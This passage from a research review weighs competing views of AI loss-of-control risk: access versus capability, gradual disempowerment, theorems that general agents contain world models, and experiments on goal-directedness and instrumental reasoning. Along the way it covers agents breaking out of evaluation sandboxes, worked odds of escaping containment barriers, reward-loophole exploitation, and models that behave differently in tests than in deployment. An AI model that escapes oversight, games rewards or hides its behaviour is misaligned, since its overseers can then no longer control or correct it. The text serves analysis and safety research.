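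Suppose a job passes through five services, and a person spends ten minutes approving each result. If the machines need only five minutes in total, the job takes 55 minutes, against five for a rival that skips the approvals. Competition might therefore push companies to remove the person, and the services could then run like a single agent even though nobody has merged them. Drexler replies that in work such as engineering design, human guidance adds value because the client has preferences that the designer can't guess. That is true of aircraft design, but less so of reconciling invoices, because few customers care how a company does it.

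The general models that companies now sell are closer to what Bensinger and colleagues describe, since one model can plan, write code and operate tools. But companies often run many copies with different tools and permissions, which looks rather like Drexler's services. Companies have not kept general capability separate from agency, though not every product is a single general agent.

### Capability is not yet power

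People who locate the danger in access distinguish what a system can do from what it is in a position to do. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world while remaining under human direction. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their proposal to replace "intelligence" with two concepts, capability and power. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. A model that gets better at chemistry in a laboratory's test gains capability, but it gains power only when somebody connects it to equipment, a budget or people who will act on its advice.

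Narayanan and Kapoor think humans owe their power mainly to tools, not biology. They therefore see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI. This led them to predict that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion matters most here, because a system that could talk people into anything could turn its capability directly into power.

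Much human power depends on legitimacy. *the mistake of conflating intelligence and power* gives the example of Donald Trump, who is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept the government's authority, whatever one thinks of his strategic reasoning. An AI system can't acquire that kind of authority just by thinking harder. But it might not need to hold office, since an adviser whom a president trusts on every decision has a good deal of power without being elected.

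In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor describe a long causal chain from a new capability to its effects on society. Developers have to turn a method into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Each step takes time and gives people a chance to intervene. Air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it couldn't remove them by improving its own design. They also said that controlling AI without giving it the right goals didn't seem particularly hard.

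A year later, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) wrote *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* after OpenAI agents under evaluation had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. They admitted they had been too sure that AI companies would take basic precautions and had paid too little attention to risks that arise before release. The guide had placed AI's risks at deployment, but an agent under evaluation already has some access, whether or not the company has a product to sell.

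Kapoor and Narayanan keep the framework and still treat the incidents mainly as security failures, the most prominent of which could have been prevented by known methods of control. They would spend extra money on controlling agents before spending it on improving the agents' goals. But they now say that control is not a solved problem and will need continued investment as agents improve. This concedes a lot to people who worry about what is inside the system, because it means the same restrictions won't contain every model.

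### Institutions as protection

By November 2026, the argument about access had become part of a wider position on institutions. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) sort opinions by two questions: whether AI could transform society, and whether human and organisational obstacles will determine how fast it does. Many AI executives believe AI could transform society but take little account of the obstacles. So do some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing the growth of capabilities. Others treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want AI to fit around them.

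Kapoor and colleagues consider both what AI can do and what limits its effects. In medicine, for example, AI might discover drugs much faster, but clinical trials would still take years. They would then ask whether regulators could make trials faster without making them less safe. They apply the same reasoning to harm. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to rely on giving every model good goals or on keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and adapt to what goes wrong, the most neglected defence.

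Resilience helps regardless of who is to blame. A hospital that patches its software and keeps offline backups is better protected against both a criminal using an AI system and an AI system acting on its own. Resilience helps less when the damage can't be undone, and it assumes that hospitals, regulators and governments continue to serve people.

### Disempowerment without a dangerous system

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and co-authors question that last assumption. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. If AI becomes a cheaper substitute in all these roles, the institutions could keep running while people lose their influence over them.

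People could lose influence even if no single AI system seeks power. Suppose two lenders compete, and one lets an AI system approve loans, set prices and eventually choose the company's strategy. If that lender does better, the other has to do the same or close. Each decision makes sense to the managers who make it, and every system does what its owner asked. If governments then draw most of their revenue from automated companies, they have less reason to listen to citizens whose work they no longer tax. People may still be able to vote or complain, but with less and less influence over what governments do.

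This view departs furthest from the combination view, because inspecting any one system would reveal nothing wrong. Each lender's system might be narrow and obedient. The danger comes from how many roles AI fills and how strongly competition rewards using it in them. The danger still depends on capability, since systems that couldn't do the work wouldn't displace anyone.

Gradual disempowerment also conflicts with the view of Kapoor and colleagues, who see institutions as a source of stability that people can reform. Kulveit and co-authors expect AI to make institutions less dependent on people, and therefore less responsive to them. Slow adoption gives people time to notice this, but it doesn't by itself give any one company a reason to stop automating. It is less clear whether the process would be permanent, because people who still controlled the law and the police could tax automated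 companies heavily or reserve some decisions for humans. Kulveit and co-authors need those powers to weaken too, and the strength of their case seems to depend more on whether that would happen than on any forecast about jobs.

### A planner that gets more access

The main reply to the argument about access, on the combination view, is that a system can get around the permissions people set. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a system can't get past access restrictions just by redesigning itself. But it could exploit a security flaw, persuade someone to give it more access or pay someone to carry a message outside. Each of these takes world understanding and planning.

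Suppose three independent barriers separate a test environment from the internet, and two AI systems start inside it with the same permissions. The weaker system has a 5% chance of getting past each barrier, so it gets past all three about once in 8,000 attempts. The stronger system has a 60% chance at each barrier and gets past all three about 22% of the time. If nobody notices the failures and each system tries ten times, the weaker one has about a 0.1% chance of getting out and the stronger one about 91%.

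Those ten unnoticed attempts matter as much as the system's skill. If the staff detect the first failed attempt and stop the test, the stronger system's chance stays at 22%. Fixing the barriers so that it gets past each only 10% of the time cuts the chance to one in 1,000. Access therefore depends on both the system's abilities and how much effort people put into restricting it. The reply is stronger for computer networks than for political authority, because stealing a password is easier than gaining legitimacy.

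### The same model with more permissions

A company could test these views by giving one model more permissions in stages without retraining it. With the coding agent that works on a billing service, an engineer would at first review everything it writes. Later the agent could change the live service, then issue refunds, and finally create accounts for other agents.

If the danger comes from people who supply harmful goals, it should rise mainly when somebody who wants to misuse the agent can give it instructions. A dishonest employee can gain little from the agent while an engineer reviews the code, but a lot once the agent can issue refunds. If all the staff are honest, the extra permissions should add little danger of this kind. If the danger comes from access itself, it should rise at each stage even with honest staff, because mistakes reach more customers and fewer people can stop them.

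The combination view makes no single prediction here, because its versions differ on whether freedom to act is an ingredient. Bengio and colleagues would expect the danger to rise. On Carlsmith's list, the agent has the same properties throughout, though on Carlsmith's later account of incentives, an agent that behaved well at the first stage might not at the last. An increase in danger would refute only a version of the view on which danger depends entirely on ingredients inside the model.

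Repeating the test with a more capable model would be more informative. Suppose the older model causes one serious incident per 1,000 tasks with narrow permissions and 11 with broad ones, while the newer model causes three with narrow permissions. With broad permissions, the newer model should cause 13 if access adds a fixed amount of danger, or 33 if access multiplies the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor would not necessarily expect the lower figure, since their guide treats certain levels of capability as necessary for large effects but not always sufficient. The experimenters would also have to separate accidents from deliberate attempts to get around restrictions, because a weaker model may cause more accidents.

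An agent's ability is difficult to hold completely fixed while its access widens, because wider access also improves its understanding of its situation. For example, an agent with permission to read the manager's email learns what the manager is planning. Holding access fixed while ability grows is also difficult, but people disagree about how difficult. Kapoor and Narayanan are cautiously optimistic that, with enough investment, better controls can keep a more capable agent within the permissions people gave it. Supporters of the combination view expect the agent's actual access to exceed those permissions more and more often.

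## Whether broad skill at pursuing goals requires a world model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in a simplified setting, any agent good enough at a wide enough range of goals has learned a world model, whether or not anyone built one into it. This counts against the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that a robot needs no internal picture of its surroundings, because it can keep looking at the surroundings themselves. If Brooks was right, a system could be excellent at achieving goals while understanding very little, and developers could supply goal-directed optimisation and world understanding separately. Many AI systems seem to support him, since they learn to act without any component built to predict what happens next, but they may have learned a world model anyway.

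### What the theorem assumes

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P(s′ | s, a), or P for short. The agent always sees which state it is in, and from any state it can eventually get to any other.

A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching a certain state at the next step, or reaching it eventually and then taking a certain action there. The number of subgoals is the goal's depth, n. A goal can also offer alternatives. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that has to either fix a machine or alert an engineer. Fixing the machine takes a long sequence of steps that must all succeed, while alerting the engineer only requires finding them. If the repair is likely to fail, the robot should look for the engineer, so the better choice depends on how the world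 works.

The agent receives a goal and picks actions. It has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent could have. If δ is 0.2 and the best possible agent would achieve some goal half the time, this agent must achieve it at least 40% of the time. Because the standard is relative, the agent isn't penalised for how hard a goal is.

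The definition covers only results, so the agent's design and training don't matter. Even a giant table of moves, like the one that plays noughts and crosses, would qualify if it had entries for every goal as well as every position.

### Reading probabilities off an agent's choices

The proof gives a procedure for extracting the world model from the agent's choices. Suppose pressing a button opens a door with probability 0.3, and an observer who doesn't know this probability wants to estimate it. The observer gives the agent a goal it can achieve in either of two ways. It can turn left, then press the button ten times and have the door open at most k times, or turn right, then press the button ten times and have the door open more than k times. The agent can't do both, so its first turn shows which outcome it treats as more likely.

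| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% |
| 1 | 15% | 85% |
| 2 | 38% | 62% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 4 | 85% | 15% |

As the observer raises k from 0, an optimal agent turns right until k reaches 3 and then turns left. The agent would switch at that point only if the door's probability of opening were between about 0.26 and 0.36. More presses would narrow the range. The observer can recover the whole transition function by repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state.

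If the agent is imperfect, the point at which it switches gives a less precise answer. If δ is 0.5, the agent may take the worse bet whenever that bet is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one, so it could switch at 2, 3 or 4. It couldn't switch at 1, because a 15% chance is less than half of 85%.

The proof uses only about n of these either-or goals for each transition, so the agent doesn't have to be good at every conceivable goal.

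This also avoids Levine's difficulty that behaviour alone can't distinguish a bad world model from a bad goal. Here the observer sets the goal, so only the agent's world model is left to explain its choices. The procedure would fail on an agent that secretly pursued some other goal or answered badly on purpose. Richens and colleagues suggest that people could use extracted models to check the plans of agents that know more than their overseers, and this limitation seems important for that use.

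### How accurate the model has to be

Let P̂ be the estimate that the observer recovers. The theorem guarantees that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Testing a transition N times takes a goal of depth 2N + 1, so a depth of 51 corresponds to 25 presses of the button. Some values of the bound are:

| True probability P | Failure rate δ | Depth n | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
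| 0.5 | 0 | 51 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 201 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 5,001 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 51 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 19,801 | 0.001 |

The third row is surprising because an agent with only 1% of the best possible chance of success has the same guarantee of model accuracy as a perfect agent, provided its goals have a depth of about 5,000 rather than 51. An agent that is competent over long horizons must therefore have an accurate model, even if it usually fails.

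The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. When the true probability is 0.01, an error of 0.02 is twice the true value, so an agent could treat the event as impossible and still satisfy the bound. Guaranteeing an estimate within a tenth of the true probability takes a goal depth of 201 for a coin flip and nearly 20,000 for an event that happens one time in 100. If staff interrupt an agent's work one time in 100, the agent could do very well at goals of moderate depth without having learned that interruptions happen.

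### An experiment with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tested the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random actions, with ten agents for each amount of experience, and then applied a simpler version of the procedure to them.

Every agent failed completely on some goals at every depth tested, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about it. The procedure still worked, and at the greatest depth the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.155 for the least experienced agents to 0.031 for the most experienced. In practice, success seems to depend on a low average failure rate, which is a far more realistic condition than a limit on the worst case.

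The experiment doesn't test the most interesting part of the claim, that an agent trained without a model acquires one. Each agent built an explicit model from its wandering and planned with it, so the results show only that an observer can recover a model from an agent's choices alone. For the most experienced agents, the error in the recovered model fell only from 0.034 at a depth of 50 to 0.031 at a depth of 600, probably because most of the remaining error came from the agents' own models.

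### Why one step or one goal is not enough

An agent that cares only about the next step needs to know much less about the world. It has to know which action is most likely to hit each target, but not how much better that action is than the others. The best action could have a 90% chance of success or an 11% chance when the alternative has 10%. Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of even a perfect agent of this kind put no limit on any single transition probability. They considered a world in which all actions have the same effect. Every choice is then optimal whatever the probabilities are, so any record of choices is consistent with any probability.

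Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, looked at agents that plan ahead but have only one goal. Each state carries a reward, and the agent maximises the total or average reward over time. The observer starts out knowing nothing, treating all possible sets of transition probabilities as equally likely, and then learns which policy is best. Harwood and colleagues calculated how much this tells the observer about the environment:

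1. A policy without memory assigns one action to each state. With 20 states and 5 actions there are 5²⁰ such policies, about 95 trillion.
2. Swapping the effects of two actions turns a world where one policy is best into an equally likely world where another policy is best. Each policy is therefore best in an equal share of the possible worlds.
3. Learning which policy is best narrows the possibilities by a factor of 95 trillion, which is worth 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46 bits.

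That environment has 1,900 independent transition probabilities, and recording just whether each one is high or low could take 1,900 bits. The 46-bit figure holds for any reward that differs between at least two states. Pursuing a single goal perfectly therefore requires only a little information about the world. So far, the result covers only optimal policies that use no memory or randomness.

The calculation also applies to some agents that look one step ahead. This does not contradict the theorem about those agents, because the 46 bits are all comparisons between actions. These comparisons rule out most possible worlds without determining any single probability.

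An older and better-known result, the good regulator theorem of 1970, is often cited for the idea that anything that controls a system must contain a model of it. Richens and colleagues consider the theorem much weaker than its reputation suggests. It shows, under several strong assumptions, that a regulator that makes its surroundings as predictable as possible must always respond to the same state in the same way. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, who proved the theorem, counted this consistent response as a model, and by that definition a heater that stays on at every temperature contains a model of the room.

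### Agents that act at random

The 2025 proof covers only agents that always make the same choice in the same circumstances. Language models usually pick their outputs partly at random, so it does not apply to them. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to random policies with a failure rate below one half.

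The limit of one half comes from the either-or questions. An agent that answers them all by flipping a coin succeeds half the time, and the best agent succeeds at most 100% of the time, so the coin-flipper's failure rate on these questions is never above one half. But its answers contain no information about the door. An agent with a failure rate below one half has to favour the better bet when the odds are lopsided enough, although the guarantee is looser for a random policy than for a fixed one. With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 25 trials, the possible error is about 0.19 for a random policy and 0.11 for a fixed one.

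Cifuentes also found that much simpler questions are enough to reveal an agent's model. Suppose the agent has to choose between the door opening once and the door staying shut several times in a row. If it prefers the door staying shut seven times to one opening, but prefers one opening to the door staying shut eight times, the door must open with a probability between about 0.188 and 0.203. Each question has two alternatives, whereas the original goals combine every order in which the openings could occur. An agent's choices can therefore reveal a model even if the agent has less general skill than the 2025 theorem assumed.

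### What an agent has to remember

Cifuentes proved that the extended theorem still holds when the agent has only partial information about the current state. Oddly, this includes an agent that can't see anything. A blind agent that wanders at random will eventually press the button ten times without noticing, so it only needs to know which way to bet at the start. The theorem covers this agent because the goals concern the true state of the world. If they concerned only what the agent observes, a blind agent could be optimal without knowing anything about the door. Cifuentes adds that penalising slowness might also make the result false.

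Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, avoids the problem by having the agent bet on its own future observations. Nayebi also requires only a low average failure rate, which is closer to how people test AI systems. A wrong bet lowers the agent's success rate more when the odds are more uneven. On a bet with 80–20 odds, an agent that loses no more than 10% of the best possible success rate can choose the wrong side at most 13% of the time. On a 51–49 bet, it could choose the wrong side every time and lose only 4%. An agent that performs well must therefore distinguish situations that call for clearly different bets, but it can confuse the rest. When the agent can't see the full state, it has to use memory to make these distinctions.

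An agent may also not be told which environment it is in. Suppose an assistant releases payments for two companies with identical screens, but only one company requires a second signature. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) proved in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* that an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both companies must have different memories in each by the time it reaches that screen. As an invented example, suppose the agent reaches the screen at least 90% of the time, the right action there is worth 10 points more than the wrong one, the agent scores within 1 point of the best possible total in each company, and delay carries no penalty. Its memories in the two companies must then differ by at least 0.78 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

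A note of which company it is working for would be enough to satisfy this requirement, and that is far less than a full world model. Yamin and colleagues can recover the workings of each environment only by also requiring that the memory can predict how well the agent would do at a set of extra goals designed to probe those workings. But the separation result could matter for safety tests, because a system that did best by acting one way in a test and another way in live use would have to keep track of which one it was in.

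### Causes and changed circumstances

An earlier paper, *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), varies the environment instead of the goal. It proves that an agent that still does well after a large range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model, a model of what causes what. For an optimal agent, the model is exact.

Richens and colleagues compared the two results and concluded that coping with changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. Suppose a server's fan gets louder whenever the server gets hotter. An agent that manages this one server can meet any goal involving heat and noise if it knows they rise together. But if somebody fits a silent fan, an agent that believes noise causes heat would expect the server to cool down, while an agent that knows heat drives the fan would not.

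This suggests that agents which keep working when their overseers change procedures will tend to understand why those procedures have their effects. However, Nayebi proved that while good performance implies knowledge of what would follow from an action, it does not in general imply knowledge of what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on a past occasion. An agent could know that sending a blunt email usually annoys the manager, yet have no view on whether the manager who is annoyed today would have been annoyed without the email.

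### Models with holes in them

The original theorem assumes one failure rate for all goals up to a given depth. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) doubt that any realistic agent meets this standard for long. They proved that if an agent is less than optimal and chooses based only on the current state and its goal, then for any failure rate below 1, there is a goal deep enough that the agent will fail more often than that. Small losses accumulate over a deep goal, much as small prediction errors do over a long plan.

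This is consistent with the earlier theorem, which fixes the depth in advance, but it changes what one should expect to find in a capable agent. Lu and colleagues argue that such an agent knows some transitions accurately and others poorly, and that it can often succeed with a completely wrong model of parts of the world that its tasks don't touch. Someone buying a train ticket online needs to know what the payment button does but can be wrong about nearly every other page on the site.

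They also developed a way to find the accurate parts by checking the agent's choices against the known probability of one transition at a time. For transitions that pass, they can guarantee much smaller errors than the 2025 bound allows. In their tests at depth 100, the limit was 0.67 percentage points instead of 5.31. In a maze with 625 cells, they placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed, and the agent reliably fetched the key and unlocked the door by a nearly optimal route. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed, the agent behaved erratically and often went in circles. The method needs the true probabilities, so an auditor could use it in a simulator or with good records but not in an unfamiliar setting.

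An agent's routine can also leave gaps in its world model. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, distinguish a model of the environment, which covers any actions someone might take, from a model of what happens when a particular agent behaves as usual. They give the example of an agent that can either reset a hidden switch at random or leave it alone, and never leaves it alone more than twice in a row. A full model of the switch needs infinitely many internal states, because each further turn without a reset gives more evidence about the switch's position, but a model of the switch together with this agent needs only finitely many. A system that learned from its own routine could therefore predict the results of its usual behaviour very well but be unable to predict what would follow from something it had never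 tried.

Untried actions matter most for loss of control. An agent's routine would not normally include copying itself to another server or hiding a result from a manager, but the agent could still learn about such actions without trying them, for example from text about what people and computers do.

### Whether the ingredients are independent

Classifying systems as high or low on world understanding, skill at pursuing goals and generality gives eight possible types. The theorems rule out one, a system that achieves many kinds of goals over long horizons while understanding little about the world. A narrow system such as a chess engine can be skilled with little understanding of the world, and a passive predictor can understand a great deal without pursuing any goal.

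A system that is skilled enough at pursuing a broad range of goals therefore also has the world understanding those goals require. This weakens the combination view's claim that danger comes from three things meeting, since skill at pursuing goals and breadth nearly guarantee understanding. It also means developers can't make a general agent safe by withholding knowledge of the fields it works in, because the agent could no longer work in them. They can still remove knowledge of one field, but the agent then loses some of its generality.

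One problem with testing the combination view is that training a model to pursue goals may also teach it about the world. The theorems imply that training must do so if it produces broad skill. Researchers would do better to start with a system that already understands a lot and vary the goals they give it.

The theorems establish less about the other steps in the argument for danger. They prove that an agent's choices contain the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. A giant lookup table with the right entries would contain the same information without planning. Richens and colleagues cite evidence that some networks trained without a model do plan internally, but it comes from examining particular networks, not from the theorems.

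The theorems also don't guarantee strategic awareness. Nayebi notes that no such theorem can show that an agent must distinguish states "that are never tested by the goals". Strategic awareness is therefore likely to come with competence at work that depends on people, such as getting a project through budgets and approvals, but not with only the ability to complete long software tasks.

The proofs assume that an agent can get from any state to any other, which, as Nayebi notes, excludes environments with permanently isolated regions. A permanent shutdown is such a region, since nothing the agent does can lead out of it. A temporary pause would fit the assumption, but the proofs don't show that a capable agent must understand permanent shutdown, which is central to the argument from instrumental convergence.

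Finally, these theorems establish what agents must know to achieve the goals they are given, but they do not address whether a system that only predicts would develop goals of its own. An accurate world model does make it much easier for someone to build a system that pursues a new goal, because a planner can use the same model for any objective without further experience of the environment.

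## Whether present AI systems pursue goals coherently

The theorems on world models describe agents that achieve the goals people give them. Only experiments can show how far present AI systems behave like that. Some experiments measure how hard a model tries at a task, while others test whether its mistakes are all in the same direction or whether it will break a rule to get a job done. The combination view requires behaviour that is directed at an outcome and adapts to obstacles, and none of these measures captures all of that.

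### How fully models use their abilities

A model that does badly at a task may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, designed a score that separates these explanations. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal:

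GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

A score of 1 means the model made full use of its abilities, and 0 means it did no better than an agent choosing actions at random.

The tasks involve simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. In one, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but each measurement is typically off by 10%. To find out what the model is capable of, the experimenters separately ask it to estimate the height of a single block and record its errors. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of the same size and always uses the two blocks it believes are tallest.

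With five blocks, a random pair makes a tower of 15 cm on average, and the tallest pair makes one of 17.5 cm. Suppose a model measures well enough to average 17 cm, but its towers average only 16 cm. It scores (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. A less capable model that could average at most 16 cm, and does, scores 1 because it makes full use of its ability, even though its towers are no taller.

The other tasks are harder. In one, the model divides blocks of known height into two towers as close in height as possible. In another, it must also build the towers while 20% of its actions go wrong and passages from Wikipedia interrupt it. The last task adds the noisy measurements. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks.

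Most models scored below 1, the score for full use of their abilities, on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close enough to 1 that the data can't rule out full use. The models fell short mainly by measuring too little. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and continued without doing so. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they were still worse than its abilities allowed.

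The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score captures a fairly stable trait. This trait differs from skill. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building towers as instructed, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan them.

These results are a poor guide to current agents. Everitt and colleagues left out models that reason at length before acting, because those models often made up the environment's replies. The score also measures only how well a model pursues the goal in the prompt, so a model could score low because it was pursuing something else, such as finishing quickly out of trained habit. Everitt and colleagues regard excessive goal-directedness as a prerequisite for using unsafe means, but a high score isn't necessarily a warning sign, because a careful assistant that measures every block ten times would also score highly.

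### A useless key

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, in mazes, where a program can calculate the best move from any square. The model was shown the whole maze and moved one square at a time towards a goal. It made more mistakes in larger and more crowded mazes. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was responding to the task and not to a familiar layout.

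In one version, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key. It succeeded in every run, a small, harmless example of pursuing an instrumental subgoal. The experimenters then removed the door but left the key. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In a maze with two equally short routes, one of them passing a useless key, the model collected the key 67% of the time. It also reached the goal slightly less often than in the same maze without a key (71% against 76%).

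A planner that optimised only for reaching the goal would have ignored the key. GPT-OSS-20B mostly pursued the goal, but it was also drawn to the key, which usually matters in this kind of puzzle. Similarly, a model might collect money or computing power because agents in its training data do, and an observer could mistake this for a strategy.

Arghal and colleagues also recovered a rough map of the maze from the model's internal activity, including approximate positions for the model and the goal. The model's moves broadly fitted this map. Some of its mistakes may therefore have been sensible given an inaccurate map, like the mistake of Levine's drone, which sets a pizza down on a busy road.

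### Steady errors and scattered errors

When an AI system does something people didn't want, it may be pursuing the wrong goal or no particular goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, try to tell these apart by giving a model the same task many times. Errors that repeat count as bias, and errors that differ from run to run count as variance:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose a company owes a customer a $20 refund, and an agent handles the request four times, starting afresh each time. It pays $19, $21, $23 and $25.

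1. The payments are wrong by −1, 1, 3 and 5 dollars. The squares of these errors average 9, which is the total error.
2. The average payment is $22, which is $2 too much, so bias² is 4.
3. The payments differ from their own average by −3, −1, 1 and 3 dollars. The squares of these differences average 5, which is the variance.
4. Variance makes up 5/9 of the error, or 56%. Hägele and colleagues call this share error-incoherence.

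An agent that paid $23 every time would also have a total error of 9, but an error-incoherence of zero. An agent that paid $17 half the time and $23 the other half would have the same total error, but an error-incoherence of 100%. Only the agent that always pays $23 seems to be aiming at the wrong amount.

Hägele and colleagues applied versions of this formula to science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about AI risk, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of models, usually with at least 30 runs per question.

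Error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning, or the number of actions it took, on every task. Difficulty could be the cause, since harder questions take more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues compared long and short answers to the same question. The long answers were about as accurate, but their errors were more scattered. This makes difficulty a less likely explanation, though a long chain of reasoning may also let any model reach more of the possible answers.

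Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right goal before they learned to pursue it consistently.

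Averaging several attempts reduces variance but not bias. If the company averaged five refund decisions before paying, the variance would fall from 5 to 1 while bias² stayed at 4, so error-incoherence would fall to 20%. In a test with o4-mini, variance also fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts averaged. But an agent that acts in the world often can't average five attempts, because its first action has already changed something.

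Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

### What a share of the error leaves out

Error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If a new version of the refund agent cut bias² from 4 to 1 and variance from 5 to 3, its total error would fall from 9 to 4, but its error-incoherence would rise from 56% to 75%. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* makes a similar point with a model whose variance is one in a thousand and whose bias is one in a million. Almost all of that model's error comes from variance, but it hardly ever errs, so its high error-incoherence is no reassurance that it won't coherently pursue goals people dislike. The critique also objects that small models'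 consistent errors came from a lack of ability, not from having the wrong goals. In one reply, the paper's side agreed that "coherence" had been a confusing word for consistency between runs.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, apologised for sloppy parts of the blog post that announced it but defended the main finding. He considers the link with task length extremely robust and the link with model size complex. He thinks people would be much better off with a model whose errors are mostly scattered, because any wrong goal it pursued would be unlikely to last or to be shared by other copies. He also says a deceptive schemer would show up as bias, since it would consistently bring about an outcome people didn't want.

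That is true only if the test gives the scheming model a reason to scheme. If the model answers science questions correctly because it has no reason not to, it adds nothing to either part of the error. On open-ended questions about AI risk, which have no single right answer, Hägele and colleagues measured how much the meaning of the replies varied. A model with one fixed aim could defend it in 30 different ways, and its replies could then vary widely on this measure.

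Hägele and colleagues also acknowledge that their tasks had clear right answers, so the training objective nearly matched what people wanted. They worry that where the two differ, steady errors would come to dominate as models improve. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* suggests that this worry is realistic. It describes four games with deliberate loopholes. Models trained on these games by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

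### Whether reinforcement learning makes models seek power

If instrumental convergence applies to language models, training that rewards results might make them more likely to seek survival and resources. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, by Yufei He and colleagues in 2025, tests whether models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue such subgoals than models trained on human preferences. Its benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 scenarios about evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned, and deception. But models from different developers also differ in size and data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the training method.

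*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) avoids that problem by giving the same test to successive versions of one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think. Its developers trained it first on example answers, then on preferences between answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions can be checked automatically, such as mathematics and coding.

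| Stage of training | Answers with instrumental reasoning | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| After example answers | 25% | 16–36% |
| After preference training | 38% | 28–49% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46% | 34–58% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22% | 13–32% |
| Final model | 12% | 5–20% |

In this model, the rate rose after preference training and fell to less than half its starting level after a full course of reinforcement learning. In a larger version with 32 billion parameters, it fell from 36% after training on example answers to 22% at the end. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that a checker that only rewards correct solutions gives a model little direct incentive to gain resources or deceive anyone.

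The final drop is probably real, but the exact rates depend on which AI model judges the answers. GPT-4o scored them, and a second AI judge agreed with it on 88% of the final model's answers but only 55% of those at the peak. The experiment also capped answers at 1,024 tokens (pieces of text), so if later versions reasoned for longer, the cap may have cut off some answers before they reached a plan. The test scores what a model writes about a scenario, which may not match what it would do. The training also used mathematics problems, which take no money and little time to solve. The experiment can't rule out that reinforcement learning on running a business for a year would have the opposite effect.

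### Changing the goal, the threat and the obstacles

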